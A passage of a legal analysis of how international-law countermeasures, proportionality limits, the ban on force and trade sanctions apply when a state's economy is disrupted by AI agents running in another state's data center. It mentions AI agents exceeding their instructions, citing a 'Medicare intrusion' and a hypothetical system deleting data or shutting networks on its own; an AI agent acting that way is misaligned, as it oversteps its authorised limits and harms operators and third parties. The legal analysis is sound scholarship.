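B will often not know which of these it is doing. The company may have an offline backup that B cannot detect, or B may delete the only copy and cause a permanent loss by mistake. If it has time, B should therefore ask A about backups in its demand. A would have a reason to answer truthfully, because the company could lose its model if A stayed silent.

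B could try to avoid the problem by copying the weights before deleting them and promising to return them. This would preserve the model but also give B one of the company's most valuable assets and the ability to run a system that it considers dangerous. Even after B returned the weights, A could not be sure that B had kept no copy. Encrypting the weights in place avoids that problem.

### When no reversible measure would work

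Suppose A refuses to act, the agents reconnect after every disconnection, and B has good evidence that only deleting all the weights would stop them. Whether B may delete them depends on how much the phrase "as far as possible" permits.

In B's favor, the Commission explains the phrase to mean that a state with a choice of "lawful and effective" countermeasures should select one that allows it to resume its obligations. If only one measure would be effective, B has no such choice. Dias reads the rule the same way and adds that a state need not choose the most reversible measure available. The Commission's commentary on Article 22 also refers to the "temporary or reversible character" of countermeasures. The "or" suggests that a countermeasure need not be reversible if it is temporary, but one word in a summary is weak support. A strict ban on irreversible measures would also leave B with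 no effective countermeasure against the most persistent systems.

A can reply that the phrase appears only in Article 49(3). Article 49(2), which limits countermeasures to non-performance for the time being, contains no such exception. The Commission also wrote "lawful and effective", so effectiveness alone is not enough. A's best argument is that countermeasures are meant to induce compliance. The threat of deletion may do that, but once B has deleted the last copy, A has nothing to regain by complying. B would have to rely on the broad reading of inducement, under which B may itself bring about the result that A owed.

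Lawyers have had a similar dispute over confiscating Russian state assets since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some argue that confiscation cannot be a countermeasure because it is permanent. Dias replies that the Articles do not require absolute reversibility, and that a state could in theory return the goods or repay the money. She expects similar objections to cyber operations that permanently destroy property, and advises caution because irreversible measures could easily amount to punishment.

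Her point about repayment suggests that destroying chips might be easier to justify than destroying the last copy of a set of weights, because the company could use B's money to buy new chips. But repayment cannot always count as reversal, because a rich state could then destroy almost anything and call the measure temporary.

The better view is that "as far as possible" excuses permanent side effects more readily than a permanent loss that B inflicts deliberately. The text does not completely rule out deleting the last copy, but B would have to show that the deletion was proportionate and that reversible measures had failed or clearly would fail. A plea of necessity would suit the situation better if B could meet its strict conditions, because necessity does not depend on inducing A to do anything.

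### What Article 51 compares

The arbitrators in the Naulilaa case condemned reprisals "out of all proportion" to the act that provoked them. The Commission used similar negative wording in its 1996 draft, which required only that a countermeasure not be out of proportion. Its stricter 2001 formula requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights at stake. The Commission explains in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* that a negative test might have given states too much latitude.

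The Commission therefore considers the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects, as well as the amount of damage. The rights in question include A's as well as B's, and the position of other states may also matter. In 2002 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body called the rule in Article 51 a recognized principle of customary law.

In the 1978 air route dispute, the American order would have cost Air France more than the French restriction cost Pan Am. The tribunal thought comparing the companies' losses was not enough. It also considered the principle at stake, because the United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many other countries.

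On that basis, the tribunal found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". It admitted that neither side had given it enough evidence for more than a "very approximative appreciation". Paul Reuter, the dissenting arbitrator, accepted the tribunal's legal analysis but had "serious doubts" about the result. The award gives B some room to do more financial harm than it has suffered. But the tribunal applied the older, more lenient wording, and both measures concerned the same air routes.

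In the Danube case, the Court found a countermeasure disproportionate without comparing costs. Czechoslovakia had taken 80 to 90 percent of the water from a river it shared with Hungary, mainly for its own benefit. The Court acknowledged that leaving the almost finished works unused after Hungary's breach would have caused considerable financial losses. But it found that taking the water deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable share of the river, which Hungary had not forfeited by its breach, and had continuing effects on the ecology of the area.

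Vereshchetin thought each effect of the countermeasure should be compared with the same kind of effect from the breach. He considered economic effects first, then environmental effects and finally effects on each state's use of the water. Czechoslovakia said it had spent $2.3 billion on the project by May 1989, while Hungary gave no figure for its actual losses from the diversion. He argued that even if Czechoslovakia should have left more water in the old riverbed, that was only one aspect of proportionality and could not make the whole measure unlawful.

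His method is easier to follow than the majority's and would give governments more guidance. But it could hide the kind of harm that decided the case, since a severe loss of one important right might be overlooked when several other comparisons favour the other side. B should therefore ask whether its operation would take away something A is entitled to regardless of A's breach. Disconnecting one company's data center probably would not, but it might if the data center also ran A's emergency services, even if the financial cost were the same.

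### Proportionality in self-defence

A state acting in self-defence usually measures its response against what it needs to stop an armed attack. Roberto Ago, the special rapporteur for the earlier draft of the Articles, argued in 1980 that a defender may need to use more force than the attacker did. Under Article 51 of the Articles, by contrast, a countermeasure is measured mainly against the injury suffered. B cannot justify destroying $800 million worth of chips merely by showing that nothing less would work.

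Courts also consider scale in self-defence cases, so the difference is not absolute. In its 2003 judgment on the Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice held that a large American naval operation was not a proportionate response to the mining of one warship. The mine had neither sunk the ship nor killed anyone.

Some governments would bring the test for countermeasures closer to the one for self-defence. The United States, Ireland and Japan have argued that proportionality should account for what is needed to induce compliance, and Denmark and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* take a similar view. Austria once suggested that necessity should be the "true criterion". The Commission rejected this approach and insisted that a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, even if a harsher one would be more effective. Dias agrees, because otherwise a state could justify ever harsher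 measures against a government that refused to give way.

A tribunal can still count it against B that a milder measure would have worked. In the case brought by Archer Daniels Midland, the tribunal found Mexico's tax disproportionate partly because Mexico could have pursued its aim without impairing the protection of investors. Vereshchetin was more cautious, arguing that requiring a countermeasure to be the only available means would import a condition from the separate plea of necessity. Still, B would be wise to explain why it did not choose a milder measure that would have worked.

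### $40 million a day against $5 million or $800 million

A disconnection would stop losses of $40 million a day and cost A $5 million a day, so the figures strongly favour B. For destruction, the comparison depends on how long the disruption would otherwise have lasted.

| Duration | B's losses if the agents keep running | A's losses from a disconnection | A's losses from destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
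| 1 day | $40 million | $5 million | $800 million |
| 7 days | $280 million | $35 million | $800 million |
| 20 days | $800 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| 160 days | $6.4 billion | $800 million | $800 million |

After 20 days, B has lost as much as the chips are worth. It would be strange if B could destroy them on day 21 but not on day 19, especially if it could have disconnected them on day 2. A disconnection would have to last 160 days to cost A as much as destruction would. A could also end the disconnection at any time by complying, so it would be partly responsible for its mounting losses. As Vereshchetin observed, the sooner the wrongdoing state returns to its obligations, the less damage it suffers.

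Even the disconnection could become disproportionate. Suppose B disconnects the data center after a week of disruption, A then has the agents removed, and B keeps the data center offline because A refuses to pay compensation. After 56 days offline, A has lost $280 million, as much as B originally lost. Article 51 does not cap A's losses at the amount B lost, but B would find it increasingly hard to call the measure commensurate with its injury.

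The figures also leave out much of what Article 51 covers. B can argue that customs and payments are essential public functions, and that A's refusal to act after a clear warning was a serious breach. A can reply that it only failed to control a company, which is less serious than attacking B directly. If the data center supports hospitals, an hour offline could cause harm that the $5 million figure does not include.

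The same operation can also affect two countries very differently. The Chinese experts quoted by Chen and colleagues point out that a loss of internet access means something different in a highly connected country than in a less connected one. They add that the harm a state perceives, which may differ from the actual damage, puts pressure on it. China, for example, would probably take a violation of its cyber sovereignty more seriously than the United Kingdom would. Perceived harm may help B predict how A will react, but it is a poor legal standard because A could make any measure disproportionate by claiming to perceive great harm.

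Effects outside A may also count. The European experts in the same group are inclined to include indirect effects on other states and third parties in the assessment. If disconnecting the data center costs the foreign companies that rent computing power there $50 million a day, the disconnection does more total harm than the agents do.

A may also challenge the $40 million figure. In the Danube case, Slovakia argued that Czechoslovakia had a duty to limit its losses and had diverted the river for that reason. The Court replied that such a principle might affect the calculation of damages but could not justify an otherwise wrongful act. B therefore cannot defend the disconnection simply as a way of limiting its losses. If B could have avoided $30 million of those losses each day by blocking the agents' traffic at its own border, A could argue that only the remaining $10 million should count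 toward the injury.

B must make these estimates before it knows exactly what will happen. Dias writes that a later assessment should consider the injured state's circumstances when it acted. This may give B more leeway for a reasonable error about the harm its countermeasures would cause than for an error about whether A committed a breach. But she also expects more precaution in cyberspace, where an operation can easily spread beyond its intended targets.

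### Harm that has not happened yet

The agents might eventually do much more damage than they have so far. Article 51 refers to "the injury suffered", which suggests that B may count only harm that has already occurred. The European and Chinese experts agree that even an enormous risk does not justify a countermeasure before a breach has occurred.

The argument for counting some future harm is stronger once A is in breach. Gravity is one of the factors in Article 51, and a government that leaves running a system that could soon disable B's power grid has arguably committed a graver wrong than one that tolerates a nuisance. The tribunal in the air route dispute also considered what French companies would have lost if the American order had taken effect. However, the countermeasure would have caused those losses, so they were not part of the injury that justified it.

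Vereshchetin distinguished probable harm from speculative harm. He gave weight to the "real and imminent threat" that Czechoslovakia would have to write off its investment, and much less to Hungary's claims about possible long-term damage, because he did not consider a "mere potential risk" comparable. By that reasoning, B could count the $40 million it will almost certainly lose tomorrow if the agents keep running.

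Proportionality is harder to judge when there is a small chance of a catastrophe. Suppose B's experts estimate a 1 percent chance that the agents will cause $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, more than the value of the chips, so a purely financial calculation would favour destroying them. An estimate of 0.5 percent would reverse the result, because the expected loss would be only $500 million. B would be making the estimate itself, probably under pressure and without access to the company's records.

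Ignoring such risks completely would also be unsatisfactory, because rare but extreme disasters are one of the main reasons governments worry about advanced AI. A court could treat credible evidence of that danger as making A's breach more serious, without converting the danger into a monetary amount of damage that B may inflict in return. The evidence could help B justify a longer or broader disconnection. It would do much less to justify destroying the chips, because a disconnection that works removes the same risk while it lasts.

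## The ban on force and the disabling of data centers

B could not bomb A's data center as a countermeasure, even if the agents had caused far more damage than the chips are worth. Under Article 50(1)(a), countermeasures may not affect "the obligation to refrain from the threat or use of force" in the UN Charter. To bomb it lawfully, B would need A's consent, the Security Council's authorization or a valid claim of self-defense. The ban also covers some cyber operations, but governments disagree about which ones, so it is unclear how far B may go in disabling the data center remotely.

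### Guyana v Suriname

In 2007 a tribunal applied the rule to a dispute over oil drilling. In June 2000, Surinamese navy boats had ordered a rig to leave waters that both Guyana and Suriname claimed. The rig was working for CGX, a company with a licence from Guyana. Suriname defended its conduct as a countermeasure. The tribunal found that Suriname had threatened force. It rejected the defence, citing "a well established principle" that countermeasures may not involve force. For this principle it relied on Article 50, earlier judgments and a 1970 declaration in which the UN General Assembly condemned armed reprisals.

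Nobody fired a shot in that incident, so a threat alone can break the rule. If B tells A that it will bomb the data center on Friday, B may have acted unlawfully before any aircraft takes off. The tribunal also found that Guyana had breached a duty, because it should have told Suriname about the drilling plans directly and much earlier. That breach gave Suriname a valid legal complaint but did not entitle it to threaten force.

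### The argument for limited force

Some lawyers think the ban leaves victims of minor attacks without adequate protection. The International Court of Justice allows self-defence only against an armed attack, which it distinguishes from less grave uses of force. On a strict reading, a state that suffers a less grave use of force cannot lawfully respond with force.

Simma (2003), a judge in the Iranian oil platforms case, agreed with the Court in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* that the American attacks on the platforms were unlawful. But he argued for an exception to the ban on force that would let a state answer hostile military action below the level of an armed attack with immediate and proportionate military measures. He drew on the Court's 1986 judgment in the Nicaragua case, which mentioned "proportionate counter-measures" by the victim of such action. His exception did not allow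 other states to join in the victim's defence.

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, argued in 2018 that a state should have more room to use force in cyber countermeasures when it suffers a cyber operation serious enough to count as force but not as an armed attack. A minority of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts also thought that a victim could answer such an operation with limited force. The argument is based on fairness, since the attacker could otherwise cause some physical damage without risking any in return.

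The main reply is that the International Law Commission considered forcible countermeasures and excluded them, as Simma acknowledged. The court did not say in its 1986 judgment that the victim's countermeasures could be forcible, and the tribunal in the Guyana case recognized no exception. The United States avoids the problem by maintaining that any unlawful use of force can trigger a right of self-defence. A looser rule would also be easy to abuse, because each side could describe its own strike as a limited response to the other's.

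Even if the exception existed, it would not apply to B, because A's failure to restrain a company is not hostile military action. On Simma's view, C could not use force on B's behalf in any case.

### When a cyber operation counts as force

Most governments that have addressed whether a cyber operation can be a use of force compare its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. There is broad agreement that an operation can be a use of force, even without a conventional weapon, if it kills or injures people or causes significant physical damage, for example by making an aircraft crash.

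Governments disagree about whether disabling computers without damaging them, or causing financial losses, counts as a use of force. Buchan explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) that a growing number of states accept that non-physical harm can qualify if it is comparable to the effects of a conventional attack. A few would also include severe economic harm. The wording of states' positions varies considerably.

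| State or organization | What may count as force |
|---|---|
| Austria (2024) | Injury, death or significant physical damage |
| United States (2012, 2021) | Death, injury or significant destruction that is a proximate result of the operation |
| Ireland (2023) | Effects comparable to force, even if neither the method nor the impact is physical |
| African Union (2024) | Depends on the extent of the damage, the duration, the targets and their locations, and the weapons |
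| France (2019) | Possibly an operation without physical effects, depending on its origin, the depth of the intrusion, its effects and its target |
| Netherlands (2019) | Possibly an operation with very serious financial or economic effects |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly sabotage of a financial system that causes widespread economic effects and destabilization |

The French and Dutch positions both consider more than physical damage. France looks at who carried out the operation, how deeply it penetrated the target, and what effects it had. The Netherlands looks particularly at how severe the economic harm was, and says only that it cannot rule out calling such an operation force. The Austrian and American statements identify clear cases of force without necessarily excluding others.

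Buchan accepts that disabling a network or deleting data can be force, but would exclude purely economic harm. In his view, the ban is about violence, and the rules on sovereignty and intervention deal better with financial losses. The distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply when an outage both disables computers and costs their owner money.

A broad definition of force restricts the state that adopts it. B might want to call the disruption of its payment systems force because that makes the harm sound graver, but A did not carry out the disruption, and the same definition would limit what B could lawfully do to A's computers. A narrow definition leaves more operations available as countermeasures.

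### Unintended damage

Suppose C means only to disconnect the data center, but its command also shuts down the cooling system and causes a fire that kills two technicians. Whether C has used force may depend on whether the ban requires intent.

Most specialists whom Buchan discusses think that breaching the ban on force requires intent. They point to May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. China accused the United States of violating its sovereignty and the conventions on diplomatic relations, but did not specifically invoke the ban on force. These specialists conclude that the United States did not breach the ban because it had not meant to attack China.

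Buchan instead reads the episode as evidence that a use of force need not be intentional. China said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy and had violated international law whether or not the bombing was intentional, while Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the UN Charter. This evidence is ambiguous because none of the three states named the rule it had in mind. Buchan's argument from states' recent statements on cyber operations is stronger. He found none that makes intent a condition of force, although the United States lists it as a relevant factor.

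Buchan would instead ask whether the operation caused the damage. The damage must be something that would not have happened without the operation and that a reasonable state would have expected. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union refer to expected effects in similar terms, while Norway considers how directly the damage followed from the operation. On Buchan's test, C would probably be responsible for the fire if it had never checked whether the cooling system shared a network with the servers, but it would not be responsible for an accident that no reasonable state could have foreseen.

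The test matters more if C sends an AI agent to carry out the disconnection. Buchan discusses an AI system that starts deleting data or shutting down networks although its developers never gave it that ability, and he treats this as a future problem. The Medicare intrusion showed that agents can already go beyond their instructions, so C could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable.

### Stuxnet and the 20,000 chips

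Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of code causing physical damage. It made centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz run at harmful speeds while operators saw normal readings. Outside experts have estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Many people attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

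Corn and Jensen write in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force but no state has said so. This silence does not prove that states regarded the operation as lawful. Iran had reasons to play down the damage, and other governments may have wanted to keep the same option for themselves. Under the scale-and-effects test, destroying hundreds of machines is hard to distinguish from sabotage with explosives.

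If C's code made A's 20,000 chips overheat until they failed, the operation would closely resemble Stuxnet and, on most views, would be a use of force. B and C could not defend it as a countermeasure by pointing out that nobody was hurt or that the agents had cost B more.

It is less clear whether the ban would apply if the code destroyed a single chip, worth about $40,000. Buchan thinks the ban covers only sufficiently serious force, while some other writers think it covers any amount. C would be unwise to rely on Buchan's view if it could disconnect the machines without damaging them.

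C would also have to keep its code under control. Buchan imagines a technician at a nuclear facility accidentally releasing a Stuxnet-type program onto the internet. He would hold the state that planted it responsible for the resulting damage in other countries, even if that state had taken reasonable steps to contain the program.

Applied to the options for A's data center, the various tests lead to different results mainly for a long outage.

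| Operation | If force requires physical damage | If lost functionality or economic harm can be enough | Possible countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection for a few days | Not force | Probably not force, unless essential services fail | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| Outage lasting months | Not force unless it leads to physical harm | Possibly force | Uncertain |
| Destruction of the chips by code | Force | Force | No |
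| Airstrike | Force | Force | No |

Under a test based on physical damage, disconnecting the data center for 160 days is different from destroying its chips, even though both would cost A the same. Under a test based on lost functionality, the length of the outage and who depends on the data center would matter more. Even on the Dutch view, losses of $5 million a day at one company might not be serious enough to count as force, unless A's economy were very small.

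C can prepare for an operation by placing software capable of an attack in another state's network. Buchan does not consider this a use of force, however significant the intrusion. But he warns that deploying an AI-enabled military system there may amount to a threat of force, which Article 50 also forbids. Such a deployment may also violate sovereignty.

### The data center strikes of 2026

Until 2026, airstrikes on commercial data centers were largely hypothetical. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, reportedly by a drone that hit nearby. The United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran the day before.

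The attacks caused fires and power cuts, and water from the firefighting did further damage. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had recovered by using backups or moving operations to other regions.

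More strikes followed. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center in Tehran that belonged to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to an article from Georgia Tech. An Iranian drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

In October, data centers became targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. On 6 October the Russian Defence Ministry said its forces had hit four in major Ukrainian cities. The ministry said the sites served the Ukrainian armed forces, according to *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By 16 October, Ukrainian drones had struck three of the six large data centers run by Yandex, a Russian internet company, and a site used by the bank Sberbank. Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation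 for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026). The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors.

### Why the strikes are not precedents for countermeasures

The law of armed conflict applies once states are fighting each other, whichever started it. As Just Security explains, Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain began an armed conflict with both countries. Whether an individual strike was lawful then depends largely on whether the data center was a military objective, meaning that it contributed effectively to military action and that attacking it offered a definite military advantage. An attacker must also take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with that advantage.

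Iranian state television said that the Gulf strikes were meant to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. That is a poor justification because an attacker must determine whether a target is military before striking it. If doubt remains, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the target as civilian. Buzatu notes in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that the public record does not establish that the Amazon sites were supporting military work. Just Security adds that the strikes were unlawful if the sites were neither supporting such work nor about to do so.

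Russia's claim that the Ukrainian sites served the armed forces is relevant to the legal test, but it would have to be checked site by site. Ukraine describes its own strikes as retaliation, but that alone does not make them lawful, because both countries are parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would also have to show that the Russian data centers were military objectives.

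None of these justifications would help B. Iran and Russia pointed to support for an enemy's forces, whereas B would be complaining that A had failed to control a company. In peacetime, B has no right to attack A's data center merely because A's army uses it. Bombing it would start an armed conflict, and the law of armed conflict would regulate the fighting but not excuse B for starting it. The International Law Commission deliberately excluded wartime reprisals from the term "countermeasures", so Ukraine's talk of retaliation is not a claim to countermeasures, though it may sound like one.

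The strikes provide evidence about the harm that B could cause. Amazon permanently lost customer data, which suggests that destroying a data center can do damage that money cannot repair. Russia will also struggle to replace the American chips in Yandex's supercomputers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If A were under similar export restrictions, B could not reverse the destruction of A's chips by offering to pay for new ones.

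### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

Some strategists expect governments to attack AI projects long before any agents escape. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state has reason not to seek a decisive lead in AI because it should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers do not attack each other because neither would survive.

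*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would begin by spying on a project and then secretly interfere with training. If that failed, they might openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. The last steps include physical strikes on data centers, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary.

A state could rarely justify disabling a rival's data centers as a countermeasure, because building a powerful AI system does not ordinarily break international law. In their Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development by corrupting training data. They find it extremely unlikely that the development itself is a use of force or an imminent armed attack. They add that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so the United States would have no wrongful act to respond to.

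They still think that carefully limited sabotage might break no rule and therefore need no legal defence. On the French view of sovereignty, however, the saboteur would need one and probably does not have it.

The legal position changes if the rival has already committed a wrong. Suppose A's government uses a new AI system to disrupt B's customs network.

- **Spying** on the project could help B choose a response, and on many views of sovereignty it might need no excuse.
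- **Tampering with training** could be a countermeasure if it stayed below the level of force and met the other conditions. Doing it secretly would make this difficult, because A would feel no pressure to comply if it thought its engineers had simply made a mistake.
- **Cyberattacks on cooling or power** might qualify if they only interrupted service. They would probably be force if they burned out equipment or foreseeably caused deaths.
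- **Physical strikes** could never be countermeasures.

Deterrence also depends on threats, and Article 50 bars the threat of force as well as its use. In 1996 the International Court of Justice explained that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb any rival data center that trained a sufficiently powerful model could therefore violate the ban even if it never attacked.

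Critics have focused on whether the strategy would work, doubting that states could recognize when a rival had gone too far or that sabotage would delay a project for long. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that deterrence can tolerate some uncertainty about where the limits lie and that the alternatives are worse. That may answer the strategic objection, but a countermeasure must respond to a prior breach, and their argument does not identify one. Violating a treaty that limits AI development could be such a breach, but force would still not qualify as a countermeasure.

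### A hospital in the same data center

A disconnection without force may still violate another limit in Article 50. Suppose a hospital in A keeps its patient records and monitoring software in the data center, and its backup system lasts for six hours. If B disconnects the whole building for a week, patients may die.

Article 50(1)(b) protects fundamental human rights, including the right to life. The International Law Commission's commentary draws on a 1997 statement about economic sanctions, in which a UN human rights committee distinguished between pressuring a country's governing elite and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people. B may want to influence A's ministers, but the hospital's patients would suffer.

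B could reply that it owes these patients no human rights duties, because they are in another country. Article 50 preserves existing duties without creating new ones, and human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade were outside the jurisdiction of the states responsible. The UN Human Rights Committee took a broader view in 2018, saying that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably.

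B would be safer following the broader view, because foreseeable deaths could also make the disconnection a use of force. Buchan mentions a similar case, in which ransomware locks a health care provider out of its systems and patients die. The attacker wanted only money, but the deaths may still count when lawyers decide whether the operation was a use of force.

B should therefore look for such users before acting and, as with E's tax system, keep them online if it can. If that is impossible, B could warn the hospital and wait until its records and monitoring are running elsewhere. Such dependencies are easy to miss, and the planners who targeted Yandex may not have expected the strikes to affect glucose monitors.

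### Humanitarian rules, peremptory norms and embassies

Article 50(1)(c) concerns humanitarian rules that prohibit reprisals. These rules matter mainly during armed conflict, when the Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals against the wounded, medical staff and other protected people. If A and B were at war, B could not attack the hospital in retaliation for A's attack on one of B's hospitals. In peacetime, the human rights rule is more likely to protect the patients.

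Countermeasures also may not violate peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. Disconnecting a data center would not normally come close to breaching one. But B could not torture the company's chief engineer to get the shutdown password, however much damage the agents were doing.

Article 50(2)(b) requires B to respect the inviolability of A's diplomats and consular officials, and of their premises, archives and documents. B may expel A's ambassador as retorsion, and may withdraw some diplomatic privileges as a countermeasure. But it may not detain the ambassador to make A disconnect the data center, or search A's embassy for the company's passwords. The Commission warned that diplomats would otherwise become hostages for their government's behaviour.

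This rule could also affect a cyber operation inside A. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are. If A's embassy in B stores its files in the data center, B may not read, copy or delete them while looking for the agents. It is less clear whether B may temporarily cut off access to the files, because they would stay intact and secret but the embassy could not use them. B could largely avoid the problem by leaving the embassy's servers connected.

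## Sanctions and other measures outside cyberspace

A countermeasure does not have to be of the same kind as the breach, so B can put pressure on A through trade, finance or transport. Dias suggests that Costa Rica could have frozen assets belonging to the ransomware groups or to a responsible state, or withheld payments it owed that state. Such measures avoid most of the questions about the use of force, and B can take many of them without help from C's engineers.

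Governments call most of these measures sanctions. In law, a sanction may be retorsion, a countermeasure or a measure that a treaty permits, and each has its own conditions.

### Sorting the measures

B should check whether each measure would breach a duty it owes to A. If it would not, the measure is retorsion, and B can take it without giving notice, even if A has not broken international law. If the measure would breach a duty, B must meet all the conditions for a countermeasure or find an exception in the treaty that contains the duty.

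The answer depends heavily on which treaties B and A have joined. The table assumes that both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and have agreements with each other on flights and investment. The GATT is the WTO's main treaty on trade in goods.

| Measure | Duty it may breach | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling diplomats | None; a state may do this at any time without giving reasons | Retorsion |
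| Visa bans | Usually none, unless a treaty gives A's nationals a right of entry | Retorsion |
| Refusing cloud services | Any commitment B has made to open its trade in computer services | Retorsion if there is no such commitment |
| Export controls on AI chips | The GATT's general ban on export restrictions | Treaty exception for security |
| Tariffs above agreed limits | The tariff ceilings that B accepted under the GATT | Treaty exception or countermeasure |
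| Freezing private assets | Investment treaties and customary rules on the treatment of foreigners | Countermeasure if it breaches one of these |
| Freezing central bank assets | State immunity, if it covers such freezes | Disputed |
| Suspending air services | The air services agreement | Countermeasure |
| Suspending investment treaty rights | The investment treaty | Countermeasure, though investors may still have claims |

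Some of these classifications are less certain than they appear. Even a tariff below the agreed ceiling can breach the GATT if B applies it only to A, because WTO members must generally treat each other's goods equally. A private cloud provider in B breaches no duty between states by dropping the company as a customer, but if B's government orders it to do so, B must check whether the order complies with its trade commitments.

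Central bank assets are the most contested case. A 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which is not yet in force, protects central bank property from seizure in connection with court proceedings. Lawyers disagree about whether immunity also protects it from a freeze that a government orders without going to court. If it does, B needs to justify the freeze as a countermeasure. In 1979, the United States froze Iranian government assets, including those of the central bank, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The freezing of Russian central bank assets since 2022 also raises the question of what states that were not directly injured may do. *Third-Party Countermeasures* (Hofer, 2025) examines this question.

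B could avoid a breach by ending a treaty under the treaty's own terms, but this is usually slow. Air services agreements commonly require a year's notice, and many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends. The law of treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty that the other side has materially breached. That would not help B, because A's due diligence duty comes from custom and A has not broken the air services agreement.

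Retorsion has limits too, though states have wide freedom to stop trading. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. But the EU takes the position that trade restrictions can be unlawful coercion if they are serious enough and are meant to extract something the other state does not owe. By that standard, B has a strong case if it demands that A stop the agents, but a weaker one if it keeps up severe restrictions until A copies B's licensing rules for AI.

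### The security exception in the GATT

Article XXI of the GATT lets a state take certain actions "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. These include, among other things, actions relating to trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment and actions taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies.

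WTO panels have rejected that argument. In a 2019 case over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail, a panel held that it must decide objectively whether an emergency exists, but that if one does, the state has wide discretion over what is necessary. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014. In December 2022, other panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify, because a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency of that kind. The United States appealed those rulings, which have no binding effect because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

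A government that relies on the exception rather than on countermeasures does not have to accuse another state of a wrong or prove one, call on that state to comply, or lift the measure once it does. It also does not have to concede that its measure would otherwise breach its own obligations. A WTO panel might not accept countermeasures as a defence, and WTO rules restrict unilateral retaliation over trade breaches.

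Controls on AI chips fit the WTO's security exception better than most measures because armed forces can use the chips. When China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO dispute settlement.

B would find it harder to justify a tariff on A's wine. It would have to show an emergency in international relations, which the 2019 panel described as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability. If A refuses to act while B's payment system fails, that could produce a crisis between them. If A is cooperating, B probably has only a domestic technical emergency. The exception also covers only duties under the GATT. The WTO agreement on services has a similar clause, but neither clause could justify grounding A's airlines or freezing its central bank's reserves.

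### Export controls on AI chips

The United States has the most developed system of chip controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that tightened it on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a data center with 20,000 such chips could exceed it by renting 4 percent of its capacity to these companies.

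The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. At the same time, the government formally withdrew most of a January 2025 rule that would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and controlled some model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, did not accuse any of these countries of a wrongful act. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions, and cited US national security. The stated reason for adding the five countries was the risk that chips would be diverted. These reasons are consistent with a government relying on security, whereas countermeasures would require the United States to identify a breach by Brazil.

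The US government gives similar reasons for restricting individual companies. On 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send them AI chips. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), officials cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced hardware to unauthorized users.

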